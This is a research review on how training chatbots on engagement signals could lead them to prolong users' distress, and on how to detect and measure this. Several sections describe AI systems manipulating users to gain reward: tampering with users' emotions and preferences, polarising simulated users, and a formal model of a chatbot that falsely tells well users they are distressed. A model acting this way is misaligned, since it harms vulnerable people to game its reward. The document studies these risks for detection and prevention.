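# Detecting whether a deployed chatbot has learned to prolong users' distress

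## What it would mean for a chatbot to prolong distress

A chatbot prolongs a user's distress if the user stays upset longer than they would have with another specified chatbot or helper. This could happen because developers increasingly train chatbots on signals from their users, such as ratings, further messages and return visits. People in distress may write more and come back more often than people who feel fine. If they do, training on these signals could favour replies that keep them distressed.

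Many people could be affected. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. About 35% used AI tools at least once in a typical week to deal with mental health concerns, and 5.5% were heavy users, meaning they used them daily or had long sessions on several days a week. The respondents came from a commercial panel, so these percentages can't be applied directly to the country as a whole.

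### How users' signals enter training

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Post-training then uses examples and rewards to shape the model's replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order. Developers first train the model to imitate a broad set of good replies written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated replies more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

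Human judges cannot rate every reply in a process of this size, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a reply or what the user would do next. It learns from preference data, which are records of which replies people chose, rated or reacted to, and its scores guide the chatbot's training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the version Meta used for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared two replies to the same conversation, and the reward model learned scores *r* such that the probability of an annotator preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher.

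Ratings from ordinary users can train a reward model in much the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one for the Meta AI chatbot on heart reactions, which users leave on roughly one message in a thousand. They then trained the chatbot using the reward model's score, weighted at 0.1 or 0.3, together with scores for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). They note that the same method could use thumbs up and down, whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the user's next message, or whether the user comes back the next day.

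Continued conversation is the signal most clearly relevant to distress. Nie's team at Meta trained a classifier to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, reasoning that another message indicates engaging and satisfactory content. But a frantic user who writes again gets the same label as a delighted one. The team also found that its user-signal models relied too heavily on the sentiment of earlier turns and could be exploited, and it kept them out of the reinforcement learning reward. It used their scores only to help rank candidate replies when choosing which to add to the training examples. The scores could still influence the model this way, but more weakly than as part of the reward.

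Return visits mostly influence a chatbot less directly. Retention is the share of users who come back within a stated time, such as one, seven or thirty days; Han and colleagues counted users as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after their first day of use. They warn that such long-term signals are much harder to model than a reaction to a single message. But retention still influenced what they trained on, since they chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. Retention can also influence which model a company releases. Nie and colleagues judged each update by a seven-day A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions of a product, and one of their two measures of success was how regularly people engaged during that week. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as a measure of success but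 treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign of usefulness. It does not say whether return visits enter the reward.

### Distress episodes and the need for a comparison

A distress episode is the time from the first sign of a strong negative emotion to relief, or to the end of observation if no relief is observed. Someone who starts writing in tears at 9:00 and is calm by 9:40 has had a forty-minute episode. If she instead closes the app at 9:20, still upset, we can tell from the log only that the episode lasted at least twenty minutes. An episode can also span several conversations or weeks.

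The prolongation effect is how much longer a distress episode lasts under one model than it would have lasted, for the same user, under a stated comparison model. If the episode would last T(m) under model m and T(c) under comparison model c, the effect is T(m) − T(c), which is positive if m prolongs the distress and negative if m shortens it. Nobody can observe both lengths, because the user lives through the episode only once. Researchers therefore have to estimate an average difference between groups of similar users, and randomly assigning users to the two models is the surest way to make the groups similar.

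The choice of c can change the size and even the sign of the prolongation effect. Suppose a user would calm down after 50 minutes with the current model, 50 with last month's model, 35 with a twin of the current model trained without the user signal, and 60 with a helpline volunteer. The current model's prolongation effect is then zero relative to last month's model, plus 15 minutes relative to the twin, and minus 10 minutes relative to the volunteer, and all three figures are correct. Last month's model is an earlier checkpoint, a saved version from a previous point in training, so comparing against it reveals what the latest round of training changed but not a habit that both versions share. The twin isolates the user signal, so it is the right comparison for testing whether that signal is responsible, but usually only the developer can build it. Comparing against a human helps show whether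 people would do better elsewhere, but not how the model came to behave as it does.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) reports a trial in which a chatbot may have shortened distress rather than prolonged it. The trial randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup to either a survey alone or a survey and one chatbot session of about twenty minutes, in which the chatbot challenged painful beliefs about the breakup. Seven days later, the chatbot group averaged 26.6 on a scale of breakup distress and the control group 32.2. At about five weeks, the control group's average had fallen to 29.0, still above the chatbot group's average at seven days. The paper suggests, as one possible reading, that the session "compressed the recovery timeline". However, about a third of the participants missed the seven-day survey, and the researchers had not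 planned the later one in advance. Because the control group used no chatbot, the trial also leaves open whether a different chatbot would have brought relief just as fast.

### Three questions that can have different answers

The claim that a chatbot has learned to prolong distress combines three questions, each of which needs different evidence. The first is whether the reward favours prolonging distress, which researchers can study by examining scores, without live users. The second is whether training caused the behaviour, which requires comparing models that were trained differently. The third is whether the deployed model prolongs distress in real people, which only evidence about real users and how they feel over time can answer.

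Suppose a woman tells a chatbot late one evening that her sister has ignored her messages for two weeks and that she feels sick about it. The chatbot might sympathise and ask what she thinks she did to deserve this, after which she would go over old quarrels until one in the morning. It might instead sympathise, mention her earlier remark that her sister has just started working nights, and suggest ringing on Sunday, after which she would put her phone down and go to bed.

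A reward model that predicts whether she will write again within ten minutes gives the question about blame the higher score, so here the reward favours prolonging her distress. But the developer may give that score little weight relative to others that favour practical help, and the finished model may suggest the Sunday call. In that case, training did not pass on the reward's skew. The model may also have asked about blame before anyone trained it on user signals, having learned the habit from the text it was first trained on or from the example replies. Real users may then lie awake because of the deployed model even though the user signal caused none of it. Or a controlled experiment may show that the signal made such questions more common, while most real users ignore them and go to sleep.

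A chatbot has "learned" to prolong distress if training made replies that prolong it more likely. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, and without the model containing anything like a plan to do it. A harmless example of an unintended result comes from Meta, where users often leave a heart reaction as they close a conversation on a warm note. When Han and colleagues optimised too strongly for predicted hearts, the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" OpenAI likewise described its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew, as "reinforcing negative emotions in ways that were not intended". Intention matters for blame but has little bearing on detection, which depends on what the training did and what happens to users.

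### Why a long, sad conversation proves nothing by itself

Even a chatbot that helps its users should be expected to have many long, unhappy conversations, so a log full of them is the most obvious evidence of prolonged distress but not enough to show it. The first reason to expect them is that distressed people are more likely to use chatbots for support. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, respondents with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support, after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who already relied on chatbots for emotional support. The interviewees gave practical reasons, such as therapy they could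 not afford, months on waiting lists and a reluctance to burden friends.

A correlation between heavy use and low mood is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot prolongs distress. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 20,847 respondents, daily users of AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey took its measurements at one point in time, and Perlis, Gunning and colleagues say that the results fit depression leading to AI use just as well as the reverse. Such a correlation could also come from confounding, in which a common cause makes two things move together although neither causes the other. For example, a severe crisis could lead to both a long conversation and a low mood at the end of it.

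Support also takes time when humans give it. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the emotions in 1,300 text chats between people seeking help and trained peer supporters. About 95% of the chats began negatively and 67% ended positively. The first clearly positive or low-distress message came, on average, 56% of the way through, and only about half of the help-seeker's later messages stayed at that level. So the first half of an ordinary supportive chat is mostly sad, and relapses are common. These labels describe what people wrote, which is not always what they felt.

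Useful talk can raise expressed sadness for a while. Users may disclose more, meaning they put more of their feelings into words, without any change in the feelings themselves. Research on expressive writing, in which people write about a painful experience, suggests that mood itself may dip too. *The Event-Specific Benefits of Writing About a Difficult Life Experience* reviews earlier work in which some researchers recorded worse mood straight after writing, some recorded benefits later, and others found neither. The average psychological benefit is small to medium. In their study of the breakup chatbot, Menzel and colleagues call the work of revising a painful belief "uncomfortable by design", and some of their participants needed time afterwards to process the session. They found an improvement a week later, which a transcript of the session would not have shown.

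A user's good mood at the end of a chat can also be misleading. *Beyond Her* (2026) studied people using role-play companions and found that mood rose within the day in every group, yet all three psychologically vulnerable groups declined for a period during the week. Depression scores in the mildly distressed group started to climb again after day 7. The evidence is thin, since the mildly distressed group's dip in mood late in the week could easily be chance (p = 0.296), but it shows why a happy last message can't replace a follow-up.

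### Flattery, unhelpfulness and difficult goodbyes

Several other chatbot faults resemble prolonged distress and often occur alongside it. The best known is sycophancy, or flattery, which Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) define in *Position* as "unjustified agreement or endorsement". Flattery can end an episode quickly. A user who hears that a quarrel was entirely her sister's fault may feel better at once but be worse off in other ways. A reply can also prolong distress without flattery. One person interviewed by Vecchione and colleagues said that the chatbot's continued questions, which need not involve any agreement, "really made me spiral worse", and that a later conversation with a human therapist resolved the matter. Her account is a single recollection, and it cannot show how long the episode would have lasted with another chatbot.

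Failing to help is also different from prolonging distress. A chatbot prolongs distress only if the distress lasts longer than it would have in the comparison case. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people readily took personal advice from AI assistants and their well-being did not improve. If those people would have felt the same without the advice, the assistants failed to help them but did not prolong their distress.

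A chatbot can also try to keep a user from leaving, whether by asking one more question or by using the farewell tactics of some companion apps. One participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues told the chatbot to stop asking questions and found that it still had "the last word". Vecchione and colleagues regard some of the features that keep people attached as deliberate design and others as possible products of training. Such tactics lengthen the conversation, but a conversation and an episode of distress can have quite different lengths. A contented user may stay an extra half hour without emotional harm, and an upset user may leave as soon as she wants to but remain upset by the chat for days.

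## When a reward for approval or return favours prolonged distress

A reward for approval or return can favour prolonged distress if the chatbot's replies affect how long users stay upset, and if upset users are more likely to do what the reward counts, such as sending another message, giving a thumbs up or coming back the next day. Researchers first developed this theory for recommender systems, which choose the articles, posts or videos that people see. The theory shows what a reward favours under given assumptions about users, but only data can show whether distressed people fit those assumptions.

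### User tampering

In user tampering, a system raises its reward by changing the user instead of serving the user better. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyse it with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of choices. The process has states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a discount factor γ that sets how much later rewards count. Training aims to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the immediate reward and r₁, r₂, … are later ones. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters. For a news recommender, the state is a record of the user's recent clicks, an action is the next recommendation, and the reward is typically a click.

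This record leaves out what the user thinks and feels. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appear in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click an article about national politics next. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable for the interests that clicks don't reveal. It influences the user's next click, and what the user reads can change it.

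They then draw a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows how decisions, variables and rewards influence one another. One path runs from the recommendation to the user's clicks and then to the reward, as the designers intended. Another runs from the recommendation to the user's hidden interests, then to later clicks and the reward. Because the interests lie on a path from decision to reward, the system may be able to get more reward by changing them. In a chatbot, the corresponding path runs from a reply to the user's emotional state, then to a return visit and the reward.

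A system doesn't necessarily use such a path just because one exists. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system can change the user in a way that raises its expected reward. They say that a system "exploits" it if the system's learned policy (its rule for choosing actions) differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. Researchers can create that condition in a simulation by freezing the simulated users' states, but they can't do so with real people. A chatbot that learned to calm people because calm people come back more often would also meet this definition, so a finding of tampering doesn't by itself show that anyone's distress lasted longer.

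User tampering differs from reward tampering, in which a system alters the function that scores it. In user tampering, the scoring rule, such as one point per click, stays the same, and the system changes the user who clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that several proposed remedies for reward tampering therefore fail here, because they require that the hidden variable, in this case the user's interests, have no influence on what the system later observes. Clicks always reflect the user's interests, just as an upset user's next message usually reflects the upset.

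*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes a remedy based on the diagram, which is to train the system only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through "delicate" parts of the world. These are parts that are hard to score and easy to manipulate, such as users' preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing them, although it may still do so by accident. Applied to a user's emotions, this would remove the reward for keeping someone upset, but also the reward for comforting them.

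### A simulated recommender that polarised its users

To see whether training would find such a strategy, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender and five users. The recommender showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user had a probability of clicking on articles from each source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, started at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. Showing a partisan user articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own side later, up to a probability of 0.75. The researchers trained the recommender by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and updates the estimates from experience. They chose a simple version because it provably approaches the best possible policy, given enough training.

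The recommender learned to polarise its partisan users. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session recommending centrist and left-wing articles, and the user's responses revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked but which pushed them further left. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles, which the user clicked. It did the reverse for right-wing users, but didn't use this strategy on the centrist, whose preferences it could not usefully change. The same pattern appeared with four users who were not part of its training.

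The polarising policy gained few extra clicks. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Even so, training produced the polarising policy each time the researchers repeated it. But they had built the polarisation effect into the simulated users, so the experiment shows that training can find such an effect where it exists, not that real readers behave this way. The recommender also had to give up clicks early to gain more later. A chatbot might not face this trade-off, since a question that keeps someone upset can also be the one most likely to get an answer.

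### Changing the users, or changing who stays

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies cases in which an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it later receives. A recommender can alter each person's interests, or it can drive some kinds of people away and keep others. A chatbot might lose its contented users while distressed ones stay. Its return rate and its share of sad conversations could then both rise even if the chatbot did not prolong distress.

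Krueger and colleagues also describe an incentive for a behaviour as present if the behaviour would raise the reward, revealed if a system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system behaves that way. An incentive to prolong distress could therefore be present in a chatbot's reward without the chatbot pursuing it, for example because training was too short.

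In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict such changes before a company deploys a system. They trained a model on simulated users' past choices to forecast how the users' preferences would shift under a new recommender. They compared these shifts with "natural" ones, meaning how preferences would shift if the recommendations were random.

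In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for a short-sighted one that considered only the next choice. But when the researchers scored the same choices by users' original preferences, the long-term recommender got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The extra engagement came from users whose tastes had shifted to suit the recommender. The short-sighted recommender also shifted users' tastes, though less. Adding a penalty for such shifts lowered the long-term recommender's engagement to 5.28 and raised its score on the original preferences to 6.21.

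The forecasting model ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly but overestimated the unpenalised one, predicting a score of 1.28 on the original preferences when the true score was −0.08. A simulated chatbot user built from old logs might likewise rank two models correctly but underestimate the harm. Conversation also has no obvious equivalent of a random recommender, since random replies would themselves upset people.

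### A worked example with two states

A small calculation shows how a reward for return could favour a reply that keeps someone upset. Suppose a user is upset this evening. If she is still upset when the conversation ends, she returns tomorrow with probability 0.6, and if she is calm, with probability 0.4. A soothing reply calms her with probability 0.5, while a reply that dwells on the problem calms her with probability 0.2. Her chance of returning is then:

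- after the soothing reply, 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50
- after the dwelling reply, 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56

A reward for return tomorrow therefore favours the dwelling reply, although it leaves her upset 80% of the time instead of 50%. The dwelling reply raises her chance of returning by (0.6 − 0.4) × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.06. The first factor is how much more often upset users return than calm ones, and the second is how much more often the soothing reply calms users than the dwelling reply does. If either factor is zero, the reward favours neither reply. If calm users return more often than upset ones, the reward favours the soothing reply.

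People may also come back because the chatbot helped them. Suppose this goodwill raises the probability of return by an average of *g* among everyone who receives the soothing reply. The dwelling reply then wins only if *g* is below (0.6 − 0.4) × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.06. If only users who calm down feel this goodwill, it must have a much larger effect on each of them to offset the dwelling reply's advantage. Suppose it adds *h* to their probability of return, whichever reply they received. The soothing reply calms an extra 30% of users, so it gains 0.3*h*, and the dwelling reply keeps winning until *h* reaches 0.2, when calm users return as often as upset ones.

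Whether prolonging distress makes users more likely to return therefore has to be measured, and ordinary logs can be misleading. Suppose a log shows 60% of upset users and 40% of calm users returning the next day. Some people may have long-standing troubles that make them both upset in the evening and likely to return. Calming such a person tonight might not make them any less likely to come back. But a reward model trained on the log could still learn that signs of distress predict return, and give higher scores to replies after which users still show those signs. The reward would then favour prolonging distress even if this did not increase the number of users who return.

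The example treats emotion as a first-order Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the reply. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025) models users' emotions in the same general way to evaluate language models' emotional support. Real distress is more complicated, because a third bad evening in a row may affect someone differently from the first.

The same arithmetic applies to approval, but a reward for approval may favour relief. If calm users give a thumbs up with probability 0.3 and upset users with probability 0.1, the soothing reply earns a thumbs up 20% of the time and the dwelling reply 14%. Anderson and colleagues argue that ratings given within a single session put too much weight on making the user feel better immediately, which would usually count against a reply that leaves someone in tears.

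Approval can still favour the dwelling reply if people like the reply itself, for instance because it agrees that they have been badly treated. In this example, liking the reply would have to raise the chance of a thumbs up by more than 6 percentage points. *Affective AI Safety* (Chandra et al., 2026) argues that a system which validates everything reflects a user's emotions back "amplified" instead of testing them against an outside view. The paper attributes this and other harms to training that rewards engagement, agreement and satisfaction.

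### Why the time horizon matters

Rewards based on the next message, the length of the session or a return visit a week later can favour different replies. Suppose the chatbot is talking to users like the woman in the earlier example, whose sister has stopped answering her messages. When it asks what they did to deserve this, 90% answer, but the subject hurts and those who answer send only four messages before leaving. When it suggests ringing the sister on Sunday, 60% answer, and those who do send ten messages as they plan the call. A reward for the next message favours the question about blame, while a reward for session length favours the suggestion, which brings an average of 6 further messages instead of 3.6.

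*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) identifies three ways in which a longer horizon, the period over which a system adds up rewards, changes the incentive to influence people. One is that it makes slow influence possible, since training with a five-step horizon can't produce a plan that needs ten steps. Another is that it gives the system time to benefit from its influence. In one example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points for the first conspiracy video, which Bob hates, but gains 100 for each one that follows, so the influence produces a net gain from the third step onwards.

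A longer planning horizon can also lead a system to account for harms that appear only later. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users trust the recommendations less. In one model, a recommender that optimizes only for the next click always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead does not.

Carroll and colleagues prove a result about influence whose reward comes late, in a simplified setting where a person can be in one of two states of mind and can't go back after the system has moved them into the second. If the best long-run average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system with a long enough horizon will have an incentive to cause the change. Distress is usually reversible, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to an upset user. Whether a system has an incentive to prolong her distress depends on how long each effect of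 its influence lasts.

The two-state example can show this. Suppose that the dwelling reply's advantage of 0.06 lasts for some number of days, that goodwill from the soothing reply lasts for some other number, and that later visits don't affect either. Depending on these durations, a reward for return tomorrow and a reward for the number of days she visits during the week can favour opposite replies:

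| How long the effects last | Return tomorrow | Expected days with a visit over a week |
|---|---|---|
| Upset users return more for 2 days; goodwill adds 0.03 a day for 7 days | Dwelling ahead by 0.03 | Soothing ahead by 0.09 |
| Upset users return more for 7 days; goodwill adds 0.10 for 1 day | Soothing ahead by 0.04 | Dwelling ahead by 0.32 |

Switching the reward from next-day to seven-day return is therefore not a sufficient safeguard by itself. It helps if users' goodwill or resentment lasts longer than their distress, but does harm if the distress lasts longer.

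Long horizons are also hard to train on. Anderson and colleagues point out that feedback becomes sparse and noisy as the horizon grows, so training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful and immediate. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) describes an emotional-support agent trained to improve a user's state, with each reply scored by simulating the next few turns. Simulating two turns worked best, because fewer could miss delayed effects on the user and more added noise from later replies.

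Companies that want more return visits therefore often reward something that happens sooner and seems to predict them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done at Pinterest, a platform for finding and saving images. Part of their evidence was that the median time to the next visit was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. Wang and colleagues note that this finding is observational, so it doesn't show that lengthening a session brings people back. A chatbot developer who rewarded session length on similar evidence would also reward long, miserable conversations, including those after which the user never returned.

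An overall gain can also hide a loss in one group, as happened with one of Pinterest's rewards. Wang and colleagues penalised recommendations that people opened and closed within a second. Overall results for the main feed improved at first, but over a longer measurement period, retention and engagement fell among less regular users. The team then lowered the threshold to half a second for these users, and the decline did not recur. If distressed people are a small share of a chatbot's users, a retention reward could affect them very differently from everyone else without the difference being visible in the average.

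### Why training one reply at a time doesn't remove the incentive

Developers commonly train a chatbot on one reply at a time, using a reward that does not depend on later turns. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) calls this approach widely adopted and argues that it does not encourage behaviour that improves the conversation as a whole. This training may still give the chatbot an incentive to prolong a user's distress, for at least three reasons.

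Most directly, a score for a single reply can predict something that happens much later. In the two-state example, the chatbot chooses only one reply, but its reward depends on whether the user returns tomorrow, so the reward already favours leaving the user upset. Developers can also use single-reply training deliberately to reach distant goals. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that uses repeated rounds of single-reply training on fresh conversations to train for the outcome of a whole conversation, such as resolving a customer's problem.

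Repeated data collection can also give a reply credit for the effects of earlier ones. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a game in which a system plays against its own previous move. Cooperating always costs half a point now but earns a full point on the next move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

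A system that maximises only the reward for its current move should always defect, because defecting earns more on every move. Krueger and colleagues trained one by Q-learning with the discount factor set to zero, so that future rewards counted for nothing. In three of five runs it still kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. The system could not see its previous move, and it usually repeated that move. Most of its cooperative moves therefore followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defections followed defection and earned −0.5. This could make cooperating look about as good as defecting.

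Suppose a company runs several versions of a chatbot, and each user stays with one version for weeks. A version that dwells on problems leaves more of its users upset, and upset users are more likely to answer whatever it writes the next day. If the company then collects these conversations and rewards replies that users answered, a reply that dwells on problems gets credit for the distress that the previous day's reply caused. A reward model could correct for this if its input included exactly how upset each user was at the start, but its input is only the text of the conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that companies already deploy and retrain models in cycles, with each new model learning from users' reactions to the last.

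Choosing which model to release can also favour behaviour that brings later gains. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of learners to consider only immediate reward, and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The survivors often gave up immediate reward for later gain. With a different selection method, which judged learners by their total reward over a set number of steps, this behaviour appeared only when that number was greater than one. Meta's seven-day A/B tests are also a form of selection over several steps. An update that leaves people upset and brings them back during the week could pass such a test even if its training rewarded only single replies.

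This kind of selection is probably weaker than in the experiments, because a company compares few candidates. Krueger and colleagues found that the behaviour became more common with larger groups of learners and more frequent selection. In their simple tests, moving learners between copies of the environment largely prevented it, because no learner then benefited from its own earlier sacrifices. A chatbot company could similarly assign users to a different version every day. But the method did not work well in their simulated news recommender, so it may not work in a real product.

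### Whether prolonging distress would pay

Prolonging distress could earn a chatbot more reward because distress gives people a reason to keep talking. People may close the app once they feel better, but want company while they still feel awful. Ueda and colleagues found heavier use among people with recent suicidal thoughts, which fits this account but can't show that a chatbot would gain by keeping them in that state.

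In *Sweet Little Lies*, Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026) argue formally that a chatbot rewarded for engagement can gain by misleading users about how they feel. In their model, the chatbot observes whether the user's emotional state is good or bad, while the user knows only the probability *p* that it is bad. The user keeps talking if they believe this probability is at least *x*. The chatbot always tells users in a bad state the truth. It gains most by also telling users in a good state that they are in a bad one with probability *p*(1 − *x*)/((1 − *p*)*x*), the highest rate at which users still have reason to believe it.

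Suppose 30% of users are in a bad state and *x* is 0.5. The chatbot then tells about 43% of the users who are well that they are in a bad state, and 60% of all users keep talking, twice as many as need support. Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception does not lower the user's expected payoff, but they compare the deceptive chatbot only with one that gives no information. In this example, the user's payoff is 0.35 with either of those chatbots, but would be 0.50 with one that always told the truth.

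In the model, users who have some sense of how they feel are harder to mislead. If their own impression is right 75% of the time, the chatbot can deceive only about 14% of those who are well, and if they know their state perfectly, it can deceive none. The chatbot also tells fewer falsehoods to sceptical users, for whom *x* is higher. Pahuja and colleagues note that users who discover the deception may lose trust in the chatbot over time, but leave this out of the calculation.

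The argument that prolonging distress does not increase reward rests largely on users losing trust. One person interviewed by Vecchione and colleagues had learned how character chatbots manipulate users who say goodbye, and said that this "has started to push me away from those platforms". *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) suggests that anger at such tactics could prompt a few more messages but would not sustain engagement. People who remain upset may also decide that the chatbot doesn't help. Each of these reactions would lower the return rate of upset users, and if it fell below that of calm users, a reward for return would favour relieving distress.

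Chatbots can also offer relief that people might come back for. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better immediately after talking with a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the topic was negative. This shows that a chatbot can earn gratitude, though the study doesn't show that grateful people return more often. Williams and colleagues also expect many people in therapy-like conversations to rate a difficult but useful truth above approval of something they know to be harmful.

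Both cases can hold for different users. Suppose goodwill adds 0.10 to the chance of return for 90% of users and nothing for the other 10%. The average is 0.09, above the 0.06 at which the two replies get the same reward, so a chatbot that treated everyone alike would get more reward by soothing. But a chatbot that could tell the two groups apart would get the most reward by soothing the 90% and dwelling on the problems of the 10%. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the recommender learned to make a similar distinction: it polarised the partisans but not the centrist. A test that measures only the average effect of distress on return could therefore find that soothing gets more reward overall and miss the users for whom prolonging distress gets more.

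## Measuring how long distress lasts in a conversation

To test whether upset users return more often, or whether one version of a chatbot keeps them upset for longer, researchers need to know who is upset and when their distress ends. They can estimate this from the millions of transcripts that companies hold. They label each user message for distress, apply rules for when an episode starts and ends, and estimate how quickly users find relief. An error at any step can be large enough to reverse a comparison between two chatbots.

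### Labelling each message

A language model usually does the labelling, since people can't read so many conversations and often shouldn't, for privacy reasons. *EMPATH* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,478 conversations about grief between Black texters and volunteers at Crisis Text Line. A small model, run on the researchers' own machines to protect the texters, gave each message one of 37 emotion labels. A published dictionary supplied a valence *v* for each emotion, from 0 for very unpleasant to 1 for very pleasant, and the distress score was *d* = 1 − *v*, so fear scores high and gratitude scores low.

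In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab describe EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 classifiers that they ran on more than 3 million conversations. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for signs such as loneliness or vulnerability. If one detects a sign, narrower classifiers look for specific cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The team validated each classifier on a small set of internal examples.

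These classifiers can find emotional conversations, but they don't measure how long an episode of distress lasts. They also tend to flag long conversations by mistake if one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of messages will wrongly flag about 10% of five-message conversations and 64% of fifty-message ones. A chatbot that only kept people talking longer would then seem to make them more emotional.

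Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) compares users' first three messages with their last three in 131,484 conversations with its chatbot Claude. The company selected these from about 4.5 million conversations because people in them sought things like advice, counselling or company. A Claude model rated the users' messages from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1). Conversations typically ended slightly more positively than they began. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) adds that no change was the most common result and that large swings in either direction were uncommon. The comparison can't measure how long distress lasts, because a user who calms down at the fourth message can get the same score as one who calms down at the fortieth.

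*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* tracks the user's state *s* at every turn. Its simplest measure is the average over *T* turns, (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)/T. This average would be the same for someone who is miserable for twenty turns and then content for twenty as for someone who alternates between the two for all forty. A second measure uses the probability m_ij of moving from state *i* to state *j* in one turn. It adds up ω_i(e_j − e_i)(m_ij − m_ji) over all pairs in which *j* is the better state, where e is the emotional level of a state and the weight ω_i makes improvements from the lowest states count most. A chatbot scores well if its users improve more often than they get worse. Neither measure is a duration, but the probabilities of moving out of a low state can be used to estimate one.

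### Deciding when an episode starts and ends

An episode could start with the first message whose distress score passes a threshold. But *DIAL* (2025), a paper on simulating realistic users, separates "general distress", which is vague and has no clear object, from "negative affect", in which the user names a specific emotion. Someone might write "I don't know what's wrong with me" and only ten minutes later "I'm furious with my sister". A rule that requires a named emotion would mark the start of the episode ten minutes late, when the user may already be making progress.

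The end of distress is harder to define. Gong and colleagues, in their study of peer-support chats, counted a message as recovered if its distress score was 0.33 or less. That threshold includes hope and gratitude but excludes neutral messages, so it would not count a user who has calmed down and is now working out train times as recovered, but it might count one who writes "thanks anyway". Gratitude was the second most common label for help-seekers' messages, after neutral, at nearly 10%, and some of it was probably politeness.

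The choice of rule matters even more because texters can relapse after a positive message. In the Crisis Text Line conversations, 84.1% of negative messages were followed by another negative one and 14.9% by a positive one, but 32.2% of positive messages were followed by a negative one. If a texter's next emotion depended only on the current one, it would take an average of about 6.6 further messages to get from a negative message to the first positive one. Reaching two positive messages in a row would take about 11.6, so an episode would be nearly twice as long under the stricter rule.

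The measurement also needs a rule for breaks between conversations. If a user leaves upset at midnight and returns at eight in the morning upset about the same thing, counting two episodes would leave out eight hours when she may have been upset. Counting one episode would include those hours, even though she may not have been upset all night.

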